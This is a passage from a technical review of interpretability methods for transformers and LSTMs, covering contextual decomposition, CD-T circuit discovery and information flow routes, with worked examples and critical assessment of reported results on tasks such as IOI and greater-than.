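For a neuron with inputs of 3 and −2, this rule gives the 3 a score of 3 when it is the chosen part. If the −2 is the chosen part, it gets 0 and the rest gets 1. The rule therefore discards any negative input from the chosen part, even one that lowered the neuron's output. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, is simpler to decompose because the chosen part and the rest each keep their share of the largest value.

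Singh and colleagues then used the scores to build a hierarchy, a method they called agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD). ACD starts from single words or small image patches and selects the highest-scoring ones. It tries adding each neighbouring word or patch to a selected group, and ranks the enlarged groups by how much the addition changes the score. Repeating this produces a tree that ends with the whole input. In one misclassified review, the tree correctly marked "a great ensemble cast" as positive and a longer phrase about failing to lift the film "out of the ordinary" as negative, and the error appeared only where the two phrases joined. In an image classified as "puck", the tree showed that the network was also relying on the hockey player's skates.

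Singh and colleagues asked 11 graduate students to rank explanations by how much they increased trust in a model. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, ACD's average rank was 3.5 out of 4, where 4 was best. But people can trust an explanation that is wrong. The students also tried to pick the more accurate of two models, and on ImageNet only ACD helped them do better than chance, though its lead over the other methods was not statistically significant.

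*Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) measured how well phrase scores from an LSTM matched the human ratings in SST. The correlation was 0.47 with the original rules and only 0.19 with ACD's, so the changes that made the method work on image classifiers did not help on the LSTM. On BERT, a transformer, the correlation was 0.31 with the original rules and 0.37 with ACD's, compared with 0.60 for a gradient-based method.

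Jin and colleagues also pointed out that the relevant part depends on the other words more than its definition suggests. In the original rules, the input from those words, q, affects the phrase's share of a gate. In ACD, it affects the phrase's share of the bias. To address this, they averaged over many sampled contexts, which raised the correlation on BERT to 0.60. Averaging makes sense for measuring how a phrase affects a model in general. It is less clearly an improvement for circuits, where the aim is to explain what a component does on particular inputs.

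### Choosing which interactions count

Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, objected to assigning all of a phrase's interactions with other words to the rest. In "The boys near the car greet", the plural form of the verb depends on "boys", but the words in between affect when the network should use that information. If those words open a gate that lets the plural signal through, the original rules give "boys" no credit for that signal.

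Generalized contextual decomposition lets the researcher choose which products count as relevant. The main setting counts a signal from the phrase that passes through a gate controlled by other words, but not a signal from other words that passes through a gate controlled by the phrase. In the forget-gate example, this moves the −0.57 to the relevant part, which becomes 0.73 · 3 = 2.19. For that product, this gives the same result as freezing the gate. The method also splits the output gate and lets the bias take any place in the order, because always putting it first inflated its share.

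They applied this to an LSTM language model trained on Wikipedia, using sentences with a second noun between the subject and the verb. The table shows how often the correct verb form scored higher than the wrong one, first in the full model and then with only selected contributions.

| Subject, second noun | Full model | Subject | Biases | Subject without bias interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
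| Singular, singular | 99.2% | 93.0% | 99.8% | 72.7% |
| Singular, plural | 87.2% | 90.3% | 98.8% | 60.5% |
| Plural, singular | 92.0% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Plural, plural | 99.0% | 100% | 7.0% | 99.8% |

The biases alone almost always favour a singular verb. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the model defaults to the singular and needs evidence from the subject to predict a plural. Frequency alone does not explain this, because the plural verbs in their test were over five times as common in the training text as the singular ones.

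The model had a similar default for pronouns. In sentences with two people, such as "The father likes the woman, because", the biases' contribution favoured "he" over "she" every time. The full model could overcome this when both people were unambiguously female, preferring "he" in only 1.2% of sentences. It still preferred "he" in 84.6% of sentences where both people had stereotypically female jobs, such as nurse or housekeeper. This default did match the training text, where "he" was nearly four times as common.

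The percentages depend on how the method treats biases. Jumelet and colleagues originally put the bias first, as Murdoch and colleagues did, and noticed its effect only after peer review. Under the old rule, the two singular figures in the last column were 14.8% and 14.3% instead of 72.7% and 60.5%. The singular default appeared under both rules, which makes it more credible than any single percentage in the table.

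### From input words to internal activations

Researchers applied contextual decomposition to transformers before anyone used it to find circuits. *diagNNose* (Jumelet, 2020) released software that could apply it to any architecture and demonstrated it on DistilRoBERTa, a small transformer. *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method* (Kersten, Jumelet and colleagues, 2021) introduced rules for softmax and layer normalization and tested them on an LSTM with a single attention head. Both rules apply the function to the relevant part alone and assign the remaining output to the irrelevant part, much like the ReLU rule of Singh and colleagues.

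The results were mixed. A subject should contribute more to the verb form that agrees with it than to the form that does not. For plural subjects in English, this held in at most 16% of sentences of each type, although the network usually chose the right verb. Kersten and colleagues could not explain the mismatch, which might come from the network or from the new rules.

All this work still measured how much the input words contributed. Finding a circuit requires measuring how much one component contributes to another, so the source has to be an internal activation. The recursion allows this because its rules apply to any split into a relevant part and a remainder. In CD-T, Hsu and colleagues usually start with one attention head's output, taking its deviation from its average as the relevant part and the average as the remainder. They then carry the split forward to a later head or to the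 output, which also required rules for the whole attention calculation.

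## Contextual decomposition for transformers

CD-T splits a head's output into a relevant part, β, and an irrelevant part, γ, and carries both forward through the network. Hsu and colleagues do this for each head in turn and build the circuit from the highest-scoring heads.

The method has two versions. Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2024) introduced the first in *Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers* and tested it on a model that classifies medical reports. Hsu and colleagues published the second at ICLR 2025, with a new attention rule, a new score, and tests on the IOI, greater-than and docstring tasks.

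### Where the split starts

To score a head s on an input x, CD-T needs the head's activation a(s) on that input and an average μ(s) over a set of reference texts:

β = a(s) − μ(s)
γ = μ(s)

If one entry of the head's output is 5 on this sentence and 3 on average, the relevant part is 2 and the irrelevant part is 3. Everything other components have added to the residual stream also counts as irrelevant.

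What counts as "relevant" therefore depends on the reference texts. For IOI, Hsu and colleagues averaged over Wang and colleagues' ablation sentences, which replace the original names with three random ones. That average still includes the part of a head's output that comes from the sentence mentioning people at all, so β contains only the part that depends on which names appear and whether one repeats. For greater-than, they used 100 sentences with impossible dates, in which the war would have to end before the century in which it began. For the docstring task, they used functions with random argument names.

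These are contrast inputs, even though CD-T uses their average. Hsu and colleagues list as an advantage that CD-T needs no "manually-crafted examples", which is true only in the sense that no sentence needs its own matched partner. In all three tasks, someone still had to construct a reference set that removes the right information and keeps the rest. They acknowledge that this choice can be subtle and compare it to choosing an ablation method. They recommend treating as relevant whichever part the researcher expects to have a counterfactual effect on the task. Mean ablation removes exactly this relevant part, β, and lets the model recompute everything downstream, while CD-T keeps β and tracks where it goes.

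### Through one attention head

CD-T's general principle is to give β only the terms that depend on β alone. For a linear layer with weights W and bias b, the rule is

β′ = Wβ + b · |Wβ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)
γ′ = Wγ + b · |Wγ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

This is the bias rule from Singh and colleagues' work on image classifiers. It already departs from the principle, because the relevant part's share of the bias depends on γ.

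Queries, keys and values are linear transformations of the residual stream, so this rule splits all three. The rest of the calculation is easiest to follow with small numbers. Suppose a head can attend to two positions, A and B, and each vector is a single number. The query is 2, of which 1 is relevant. The keys and values are as follows, with the relevant part first in each sum:

| | Position A | Position B |
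|---|---|---|
| Key | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Value | 3 + 1 = 4 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

CD-T then takes four steps:

1. Multiply the relevant query by the relevant keys. This gives relevant attention scores of 2 for A and 0 for B. The full scores are 6 and 2, so the remainders are 4 and 2. (With longer vectors, the head also divides the scores by the square root of the key's length.)
2. Apply softmax to the relevant scores alone, which gives relevant weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The full weights are 0.98 and 0.02, so the remainders are 0.10 and −0.10.
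3. Multiply the relevant weights by the relevant values and add them up: 0.88 · 3 + 0.12 · 0 = 2.64. The full result is 3.96, so the remainder is 1.32.
4. Apply the linear rule again to turn this result into the head's output.

Subtraction ensures that the parts add up exactly at every step, but not that 2.64 is the right share for the source. The softmax step in particular leads to an odd result.

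The relevant weights always sum to 1, however little the source affects the attention scores. Suppose the source supplies 3 of A's value, as before, but nothing to the query or the keys. Both relevant scores are then 0, and softmax turns them into equal weights of 0.5. The source is credited with only 0.5 · 3 = 1.5, although the head attends to A with a weight of 0.98 and passes on 2.95 of the source's 3. In a sentence with 15 positions, the relevant weight would be only 1/15. The first version of CD-T avoided this by leaving the attention weights undivided and splitting only the values, which credits the source with the full 2.95. Hsu and colleagues reported at the time that this was easier to implement and produced reliable results.

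In return, the newer rule can credit a source for steering attention, but only where the source affects both the query and the key. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads steer attention through the query alone. They turn the copying heads away from the repeated name by writing to the final position, which changes the queries there. The names' keys are at earlier positions, which nothing written at the final position can reach, so the relevant part of those keys is zero. When the source is an S-inhibition head at the final position, the equations therefore assign its effect on attention to the names entirely to the remainder.

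CD-T nevertheless ranked most of the S-inhibition heads highly, possibly because a head that writes a large vector to the final position also changes the value that the copying heads read there, and CD-T does count this change as relevant. If so, CD-T identified the right heads without measuring their function.

### Layer normalization and MLPs

The published equations cover linear layers and attention. For everything else, Hsu and colleagues refer to the earlier papers on LSTMs and image classifiers. However, the first version of their paper includes a rule for ReLU, which averages over the two orders in which β and γ could be added. The principle in the later version suggests a different rule, which applies ReLU to β alone.

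Layer normalization matters more, because it comes before every head and MLP in GPT-2. Normalizing the relevant part β alone would scale a tiny β up to the size of a large one, so a head that contributed almost nothing would look important after a single layer. Freezing the divisor keeps the relevant and irrelevant parts in proportion.

*DePass* (2025), a later method of the same kind, carries many parts forward at once instead of CD-T's two. It keeps the original attention weights, scales all the parts by the same normalization factor, and distributes each MLP neuron's output among them. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) reimplemented CD-T for several model families, including Llama and Qwen, in *CircuitKIT*, a software library for circuit analysis. They describe two parts of their version as approximations: the division of interaction terms in gated MLPs, and the treatment of rotary position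 embeddings, which mark a token's position by rotating its query and key.

### From scores to a circuit

The search runs backward from the output:

1. Take the model's output as the target.
2. For every head upstream of the target, split that head's activation and carry the parts forward to the target.
3. Score each head and add the highest scorers to the circuit.
4. Prune heads that the circuit does not need.
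5. Make the new heads the targets and repeat.

The search stops when the circuit performs about as well as the full model, when another round brings no improvement, or when no heads remain upstream.

If the target is the output, the score can simply be the task score of the relevant part. For IOI, this is the relevant part of the logit for "Mary" minus the relevant part of the logit for "John". If the targets are other heads, there is no task score to use, so Hsu and colleagues compare the sizes of the two parts:

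R(s, T) = Σₜ ‖βₜ‖₁ / ‖γₜ‖₁

T is the set of target heads, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of a vector's absolute values. If a target's relevant part is (2, −1) and its irrelevant part is (4, 2), the score is 3/6 = 0.5. A relevant part of (−2, 1) would also score 0.5, although it pushes the target in the opposite direction. The score therefore measures how much a head matters to the target, but not whether it helps or hurts. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge this and see some benefit in it, because the IOI circuit includes "negative" heads that lower the right answer's logit.

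The score also combines direct and indirect influence, because CD-T follows the relevant part along every route from source to target, including routes through heads in between. A head in layer 3 that affects a head in layer 9 only through layer 6 can still get a high score for the layer 9 head. The algorithm therefore returns a set of nodes without identifying the edges between them.

Several practical adjustments sit on top of the equations:

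- **Cutoff.** In the main comparison, Hsu and colleagues kept the heads above a percentile that they varied from the 90th to the 99th. For GPT-2 small, with its 144 heads, this means between about 14 heads and one or two per round. They found that the distribution of scores varied too much for any one rule to work everywhere.
- **Rescaling by layer.** Scores from different layers can differ in size merely because of the number of steps between source and target. Hsu and colleagues therefore divide each score by the average for its layer. A side effect is that the strongest head in an unimportant layer can look as good as the strongest head in an important one.
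- **Sign fix.** After many layers, the two parts can become very large with opposite signs, such as 100 and −99. To keep the numbers stable, the method sets one of them to 0 and the other to their sum, here 1. The total stays correct, but the record of two opposing contributions disappears.

The pruning step is an intervention. As printed, the algorithm removes a head if the circuit's task score rises without it, and it measures that score by ablating everything outside the circuit. The stopping rule uses the same measurement. CD-T therefore finds circuits by using decomposition to select candidate heads and ablation to test them. The printed pruning rule would also tend to remove negative heads, since the score rises without them. In the text, however, Hsu and colleagues say that they often just removed the heads with the smallest effect, and sometimes pruned nothing.

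### Tests against manual circuits and random ones

In the first version, Hsu and colleagues tested CD-T on a BERT model they had trained to extract prostate cancer grades from pathology reports, with 85.8% accuracy. They compared it with path patching, which Wang and colleagues used to measure direct effects. The CD-T circuit recovered 46.0% of the full model's logit for the correct grade, compared with 41.9% for the path patching circuit and about 1% for random heads. But the CD-T circuit had 30 heads and the path patching circuit had 18, so the comparison does not show which method chooses better heads at a given circuit size.

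For the published version, Hsu and colleagues used GPT-2 small for IOI and greater-than, and the four-layer attention-only model for docstrings. They searched on 25 IOI sentences or 100 examples of the other tasks, and evaluated the circuits on another 100. Circuits could include only attention heads, and in GPT-2 small all the MLPs stayed active whichever heads were selected.

One test of CD-T was how well it recovers the heads in circuits that people had found by hand. The measure was ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen head from the manual circuit ranks above a randomly chosen head from outside it. CD-T averaged 97% over the three tasks, compared with 50% for a random ranking. That still leaves room for mistakes when circuits are small. The manual greater-than circuit has 8 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, so at 97% a circuit head would rank below about four heads from outside the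 circuit on average.

Hsu and colleagues ran ACDC and edge attribution patching on the same tasks, adapting both to select nodes instead of edges. Attribution patching did slightly worse than CD-T on IOI and greater-than. ACDC was no better on any task and took hours, while CD-T took seconds. The researchers attribute CD-T's better results to its success in finding negative heads and backup heads, which take over when the main copying heads fail. Because ACDC and attribution patching were adapted to select nodes, the results don't show how CD-T compares with them at finding edges.

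Hsu and colleagues also compared the best CD-T circuits with random circuits of increasing size, repeating the sampling ten times. The CD-T circuits for IOI and greater-than were small. The IOI circuit contained 0.4% of the nodes, where a node was a head at one position, and the greater-than circuit contained 5.5% of the heads. The docstring circuit was larger, with 31.3% of the heads. Hsu and colleagues tested whether each CD-T circuit was more faithful than at least 80% of the random ones, though they summarize the result by calling CD-T's circuits "80% more faithful". The IOI and greater-than circuits passed this test against random circuits with up to about 60% of the model's nodes, and the docstring circuit passed it against those with up to 80%.

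This rules out luck, but it is a fairly easy test to pass, because the IOI circuit relies on a few heads that copy the name and a few that direct them, and a random 60% of the model will usually lack several of these. A more demanding test adds heads in order of importance and measures how many are needed to match the full model. CD-T needed fewer than attribution patching on all three tasks, but the manual circuits performed better than those from either method at equal size.

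Two of the tasks come with detailed scores:

| Task | Circuit | Heads | Task score | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | Full model | 144 | 0.817 | 99.2% |
| | Manual | 8 | 0.768 | 98.9% |
| | CD-T | 8 | 0.761 | 98.1% |
| Docstring | Full model | 32 | 3.661 | 100% |
| | Manual | 8 | 2.884 | 54% |
| | Manual, extended | 11 | 3.524 | 66% |
| | CD-T | 10 | 3.235 | 57% |

On greater-than, CD-T's circuit does almost as well as the manual one with the same number of heads. How much the heads contribute to the full model's performance is harder to determine, because the MLPs contribute much of the performance on this task and none of them were ablated. Faithfulness corrects for this by subtracting the score with all heads ablated. Hsu and colleagues report that score as −2.095, but the score is a difference between two probabilities, which can't be below −1. The figure is identical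 to the one for docstring and is probably a copying error. Without the correct value, the circuit's faithfulness can't be calculated from the table.

On the docstring task, CD-T's circuit has a faithfulness of 0.93, compared with 0.87 for the manual circuit and 0.98 for the extended one. However, its accuracy, in the last column, is just 57%, even though Hsu and colleagues tested only examples that the full model gets right. A circuit can recover most of the average score while getting many individual answers wrong, because the average gives as much weight to a wide margin on an easy example as to a narrow one that decides the answer.

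The reference circuit has the same weakness. Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, warned that their circuit recovers at most half of the model's performance. They later added three heads that improved performance. CD-T found all three, along with five of the original eight and one head that appears in neither version. The printed list of CD-T's heads has ten entries but repeats one, so the circuit may have nine. The ROC AUC test used the original eight heads as its reference, so it counts the three added heads as errors.

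### The IOI circuit head by head

Hsu and colleagues also traced the IOI circuit step by step. Wang and colleagues had sorted its 26 heads by function, and the table compares their list with the heads that CD-T ranked highly. In each head's label, the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.

| Function | Manual circuit | Found with CD-T |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the right name to the output | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | All three |
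| Lower the right name's score | 10.7, 11.10 | Both |
| Back up the copying heads | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | Three of the eight: 10.2, 10.6, 10.10 |
| Steer attention away from the repeated name (S-inhibition) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 7.3, 7.9, 8.10 |
| Detect the repetition by matching earlier context (induction) | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, and also 5.10 |
| Detect the repetition directly | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | 3.0 |
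| Record the previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | 4.11, with 2.2 close behind |

CD-T agrees best with the manual analysis near the output and less well further back. Head 3.0 scored so highly that it obscured the other two heads that detect repetition directly. CD-T's candidates for recording the previous token also included some heads that the manual analysis does not mention. These could be errors or real members of the circuit that Wang and colleagues missed, and the ranking alone is not enough to tell which.

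In this analysis, Hsu and colleagues departed from their own algorithm and followed Wang and colleagues in choosing which positions to examine and which heads to target at each step. For example, they looked for heads that mattered to the copying heads at the final position because the earlier study had shown that this was the place to look. The results therefore show that CD-T's scores identify mostly the right heads when researchers already know which targets and positions to examine. The ROC AUC test used the automatic search, so it is better evidence that the method can find the right heads unaided, though only for whole heads, not for heads at particular positions.

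They also found that the scale of the scores varied greatly between steps, and they had no way to put them on a common scale. A score of 0.5 may therefore mean something quite different for one target than for another. This is a drawback because one attraction of dividing a total into contributions is that the contributions should be comparable.

### When MLPs can enter the circuit

Limiting the search to heads simplified comparison with earlier work, but it also removed a source of disagreement. Seth and colleagues included MLPs as well when they ran their reimplementation on IOI in GPT-2 small. The 15 highest-scoring nodes were the model's 12 MLPs and three heads, and none of those heads belonged to the manual circuit. Edge attribution patching recovered 60% of the manual circuit's heads in the same experiment.

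CD-T's circuit still did well on faithfulness, scoring 0.894 when Seth and colleagues replaced the activations outside it with those from a contrast input, and 1.000 when they set those activations to zero. But a high score is less impressive for a large circuit, and the same sparsity setting kept about 70% of the nodes in their experiment on a Llama model.

The reimplementation admits MLPs and uses only ordinary task inputs, whereas Hsu and colleagues took their averages from contrast sets. Its result is therefore not a failed replication of their 97%. Without a contrast set, β includes everything about the sentence that differs from the average, and much of that is unrelated to choosing a name. An unsigned score based on size may also favour MLPs simply because they write large vectors to the residual stream. The experiment does not separate these explanations, but it shows how much CD-T's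 agreement with the manual circuit can depend on the set-up.

Seth and colleagues also used the scores to prune Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They deleted the lowest-scoring 30% of its heads and MLPs and tested it on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. With CD-T's scores, the model kept 50.2% of its original accuracy, slightly less than the 51.9% it kept after random deletion. The best circuit method, which learns a mask over the components, kept 98.6%. This was a single run on one task, and finding a circuit is different from ranking components for removal, but a useful measure of importance should still have beaten random deletion.

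### Adding a sign and dropping the contrast set

Nobody can easily write contrast sentences for ordinary text such as product reviews. Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, adapted CD-T to sentiment classification with two changes. They compute each head's average over ordinary examples, with equal numbers from each class, so that the average favours no label. They also replace the unsigned score with one that measures support for the right label. At the output, this is the relevant part of the right label's logit minus the average for the other labels. At an internal target, it is

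R(s, t) = β · v / ‖v‖

where v is the direction in the residual stream that raises the right label's logit relative to the others. A positive score means that the head pushes towards the right answer, and a negative score means that it pushes away.

The new score can miss heads that work indirectly, because it measures whether an internal contribution points directly at the answer. A head that steers another head's attention may write a vector with no particular relation to any output word, so it could score near zero and still be essential. The original score does not account for sign, but it does not have this bias.

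Nur'aini and colleagues used Indonesian text to search for circuits in two Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The circuits had on average 63 of the 512 heads in the smaller model and 53 of the 672 in the larger one. The table gives their results for Indonesian. "Kept" is the share of the full model's accuracy that remains when only the selected heads are active, and "lost" is the share that disappears when only those heads are ablated. Each comparison group has as many heads as the circuit.

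| Heads | Kept, 1B | Lost, 1B | Kept, 3B | Lost, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 81.0% | 52.8% | 73.4% | 53.9% |
| Most negative scores | 39.1% | 3.9% | 34.8% | 31.3% |
| Scores near zero | 41.2% | 1.8% | 37.5% | 9.8% |
| Random heads outside the circuit | 43.0% | 14.1% | 37.9% | 4.3% |

The circuit heads clearly matter more than the other heads in both models, which is good evidence that a form of CD-T can work on natural text without a contrast set. These results support the adapted method as a whole but do not isolate the benefit of the sign, because the circuit heads were compared with other heads and not with circuits chosen using the old score.

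The second row directly tests whether a negative score means that a head works against the right answer. If it did, removing the heads with negative scores should have improved accuracy. Removing them made little difference in the smaller model and cut accuracy by nearly a third in the larger one, far more than removing random heads did. On balance, the heads that CD-T counted as opposing the answer were helping the larger model reach it.

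## Information flow routes

Information flow routes (IFR), Ferrando and Voita's method, starts with the final state of the residual stream at the last position and traces it back to the earlier vectors that account for most of it. CD-T instead starts with one component and follows its share of the computation forward. IFR takes one forward pass, needs no contrast input, and produces a graph for one prediction on one text.

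In IFR's graph, the nodes are states of the residual stream, whereas in most circuit work they are heads and MLPs. Each token position has two states per layer, one after the heads have added their output and one after the MLP has. The heads and MLPs are edges, because they carry vectors from one state to the next.

### Splitting attention by source token

The first step is to list the terms that make up each state. An MLP adds one vector, but attention is harder to break into terms because each head combines information from many positions.

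Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote a head's output at position t as a sum over the tokens it attends to:

output(t) = Σⱼ α(t, j) · f(xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the vector at position j, α(t, j) is the attention weight, and f combines the head's value and output transformations. With the attention weights frozen, each term is the vector that one token contributes through this head.

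The attention weight, which many earlier studies had used to measure a token's importance, ignores the length of f(x). A token with a weight of 0.9 and an f(x) of length 0.2 supplies a vector of length 0.18, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and an f(x) of length 5 supplies one of length 0.5. BERT's heads put a lot of weight on the special token that separates two passages, but Kobayashi and colleagues found that its vectors tend to be short where its weights are large (a rank correlation of −0.69), so it supplies little. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although the attention weights showed almost no such pattern.

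In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) extended the split to the whole attention block, including the residual connection and layer normalization. They held the divisor in the normalization fixed, so the terms still add up exactly. They then compared the length of what a token receives from other tokens with the length of what it keeps from itself. Other tokens accounted for only 18.8% of the combined length in BERT-base and 16.2% in RoBERTa-base. Based on attention weights alone, those shares would have been 97% and 96%. At most states, then, the largest term is the previous state, and the rest consists of many small vectors from the heads.

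In GPT-2 and most later models, normalization comes before the heads, so IFR includes the frozen divisor in f. With h for the head, the state after attention is

x′(t) = x(t) + Σₕ Σⱼ αₕ(t, j) · fₕ(xⱼ)

where j runs over position t and all earlier ones. At the last position of a 15-token sentence, GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer and 15 positions to attend to, so this sum has 181 terms: 180 from the heads and one from the residual connection.

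### How close each vector lies to the sum

Length is a poor guide when vectors point in different directions. Two long vectors that cancel contribute nothing together, but both would look important. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, therefore measured how close each vector lies to the sum. They called the method ALTI, short for Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions. IFR borrows its formula for a single sum. If y = z₁ + … + zₘ, then

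proximity(zⱼ, y) = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖zⱼ − y‖₁)

importance(zⱼ, y) = proximity(zⱼ, y) / Σₖ proximity(zₖ, y)

As before, ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Proximity is greatest when a vector equals the sum, and it is zero when the vector is at least as far from the sum as the zero vector is.

For example, the vectors (5, 0), (1, 2) and (−2, 0) add up to (4, 2), which has a size of 6. The last column of the table shows the same calculation with all the vectors rotated 45 degrees clockwise.

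| Vector | Distance to the sum | Proximity | Importance | Importance after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| (1, 2) | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| (−2, 0) | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The vector (−2, 0) gets no importance because it points against the sum, even though the sum would have been (6, 2) without it. Importances therefore differ from contributions, because the formula drops opposing vectors instead of giving them negative shares. The IOI heads that lower the right name's logit may still get some importance. Such a head writes against the name's direction, but that is only one direction in the residual stream, and the head's vector may still lie close to the sum overall.

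The formula also lowers a vector's proximity when an entry overshoots the sum. The 5 in (5, 0) exceeds the 4 in the sum, so the vector gets a proximity of 3 instead of 5. If no entry overshoots or has the wrong sign, each vector's importance is exactly its share of the total size. When vectors cancel strongly, the importance can be undefined. In 10 + (−5) = 5, both terms have a proximity of zero, so the importance would be zero divided by zero.

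Another weakness is that the importances depend on the choice of axes, as the rotation in the table shows. Apart from some details of normalization, rotating a model's residual stream and adjusting its weights to match would leave every prediction unchanged, but it would change the importances and could change the routes. Using ordinary straight-line distance (the ℓ2 norm) would avoid this. Ferrando and colleagues preferred the sum of absolute differences because a few coordinates in trained transformers hold very large values, and squaring the differences would let those coordinates dominate. These large values also suggest that the axes of a trained model are not entirely arbitrary.

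In experiments with ALTI, measuring importance by closeness to the sum worked better than measuring it by vector length. The experiments deleted the words that each version of the method ranked highest and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell, averaged over several amounts of deletion. For BERT on movie reviews, the average fall was 0.134 using vector lengths, 0.300 using straight-line distance to the sum, and 0.317 using absolute differences. These results concern input words, which ALTI scores by multiplying the importances through all the layers. IFR applies the formula only one step at a time, to choose components, so the results support that use only indirectly.

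### From the next state to the prediction

ALTI doesn't use the model's output layer, so its scores are the same for every possible answer. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) addressed this with ALTI-Logit, which starts from the signed contributions that each attention block and MLP makes directly to a chosen token's logit. It then uses ALTI to trace the attention contributions back to the input words.

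In one example, the model predicts the word "time". Two states in the middle of the network add 10 and 4 to its logit. The input word "upon" makes up half of the first state and a quarter of the second, so it contributes 10 · ½ + 4 · ¼ = 6. Subtracting the result of the same calculation for a wrong answer explains why the model gave one token a higher logit than another. When GPT-2 small had to predict "has" or "have", this version of the method correctly pointed to "report", the subject of the sentence.

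Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI-Logit on grammar tasks and on IOI by checking how highly it ranked the word that determines the right answer. It did better than methods based on gradients or on deleting words. A simpler version, which assumes that each position keeps representing its own input token, did about as well except when the important word was far from the prediction. The test assumes that the model relies on the same word a linguist would. ALTI-Logit counts what MLPs add to the logit but, as Arras and colleagues note, does not trace that contribution any further back.

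IFR keeps ALTI's local measure and leaves out the projection onto a logit. If only the second coordinate in the worked example affects the choice between "Mary" and "John", then (5, 0) contributes nothing to the choice, but IFR still gives it an importance of 0.5. IFR explains how the model built the whole final state, and the answer is only one part of that state. The routes are the same whichever token's logit the researcher wants to explain.

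### Tracing the routes

The algorithm works from the top of the network down:

1. Run the model on the text and store its activations.
2. Start with the final state at the last position.
3. Calculate the importance of every vector that flows into this state.
4. Keep the vectors whose importance is above a threshold τ, and add the states they came from to the graph.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for those states until the trace reaches the input embeddings.

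In their experiments, Ferrando and Voita applied the threshold to each combination of head and source position. They rescaled the importances of the remaining vectors and summed them for each pair of connected positions. They used thresholds of 0.03 or 0.04 for GPT-2 small and 0.01 for Llama 2 7B.

IFR applies the same threshold to sums with very different numbers of terms. An MLP's output is added only to the state before it, whereas a vector from a head can be summed with 180 others. MLPs therefore tend to get higher importances, which Ferrando and Voita acknowledge. They suggest setting a separate threshold for MLPs but did not try this. Longer texts make the imbalance worse, since a head that spreads its attention over more positions splits its output into smaller vectors. Many vectors just below the threshold could together make up a large part of a state, and IFR would drop them all.

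IFR also treats each MLP as a single block. It can show that an MLP supplied a large part of a state, but it then traces back from the MLP's whole input without identifying which parts of that input affected the output. For example, if an MLP receives information about both a sentence's subject and its punctuation, IFR finds the same routes into the MLP regardless of which information the MLP used.

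IFR treats the attention weights as fixed, so it does not measure how the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit affect attention. These heads can still appear in the routes if the vectors they write make up enough of the state at the final position.

### Routes for IOI and greater-than

A set of routes describes only one text, so Ferrando and Voita counted how often each head appeared in the routes across many examples of a task. They counted a head as active on an example if at least one of its vectors passed the threshold.

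On IOI in GPT-2 small, the most active heads were largely those in Wang and colleagues' manual circuit, but several heads outside it also appeared in almost every example. Ferrando and Voita then ran IFR on contrast sentences with three different names, none repeated, and subtracted each head's frequency on these sentences from its frequency on the IOI sentences. The extra heads disappeared because they had been active on both kinds of sentence, which suggests that they do something general that the model needs for most text. The heads that record the previous token, which are in the manual circuit, were also important for both.

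The subtraction requires a contrast input, which IFR was meant to make unnecessary. Someone still has to design the comparison that separates the task-specific heads from the generic ones.

For the greater-than task, Hanna and colleagues used contrast sentences in which the first year ends in "01". Ferrando and Voita found that the heads important for the original task were just as important for these sentences. They argue that this is because the model still has to avoid "00" as the second year. When they ended the first year in "00" instead, so that no ending was too low, the greater-than heads became less important. They conclude that patching is fragile because its results depend on a template that a person chose.

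Patching does depend on the template, but this experiment is weak evidence against it. The difference in IFR's own frequencies changed between "01" and "00", so IFR is just as sensitive to the template when researchers use it to make a comparison. A frequency also records only whether a head was active, whereas patching responds to what the head wrote. A head that copies the first year to the final position might be active on both "32" and "01" but write a different vector each time, a difference that patching would detect and subtracting frequencies would miss. The "01" result is compatible with the earlier study, although Ferrando and Voita describe it as a contradiction.

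The IFR paper also objects that patching is vulnerable to self-repair, in which later components sometimes compensate for an ablated one and hide its effect. IFR avoids this because it doesn't alter the model's computation, but for the same reason it cannot show whether the model would have performed as well without the component.

### Heads in Llama 2 that no template would find

IFR's clearest advantage is its coverage. Ferrando and Voita ran it on 1,000 sentences of ordinary web text in Llama 2 7B and recorded how important each head and MLP was at every token. They plotted the tokens so that those with similar patterns of importance lay close together.

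Function words such as prepositions and determiners formed separate clusters by part of speech, while nouns, verbs and other content words mostly mixed in one large cluster. The patterns depended more on the current token than on the next one. They also differed between the first and later pieces of words that the tokenizer had split. For the same reason, numbers formed two clusters, one for first digits and one for later digits.

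Some attention heads account for these patterns. Ferrando and Voita defined a previous-token head as one that gets more than half of its influence from the preceding token at least 70% of the time. Almost every such head was by far the most important in its layer. In the lower layers they also found subword-merging heads, which carry information from earlier pieces of a word to later ones and contribute almost nothing at the first piece. Researchers had already found both types in translation models, and Ferrando and Voita used IFR to show how important they are in a general language model.

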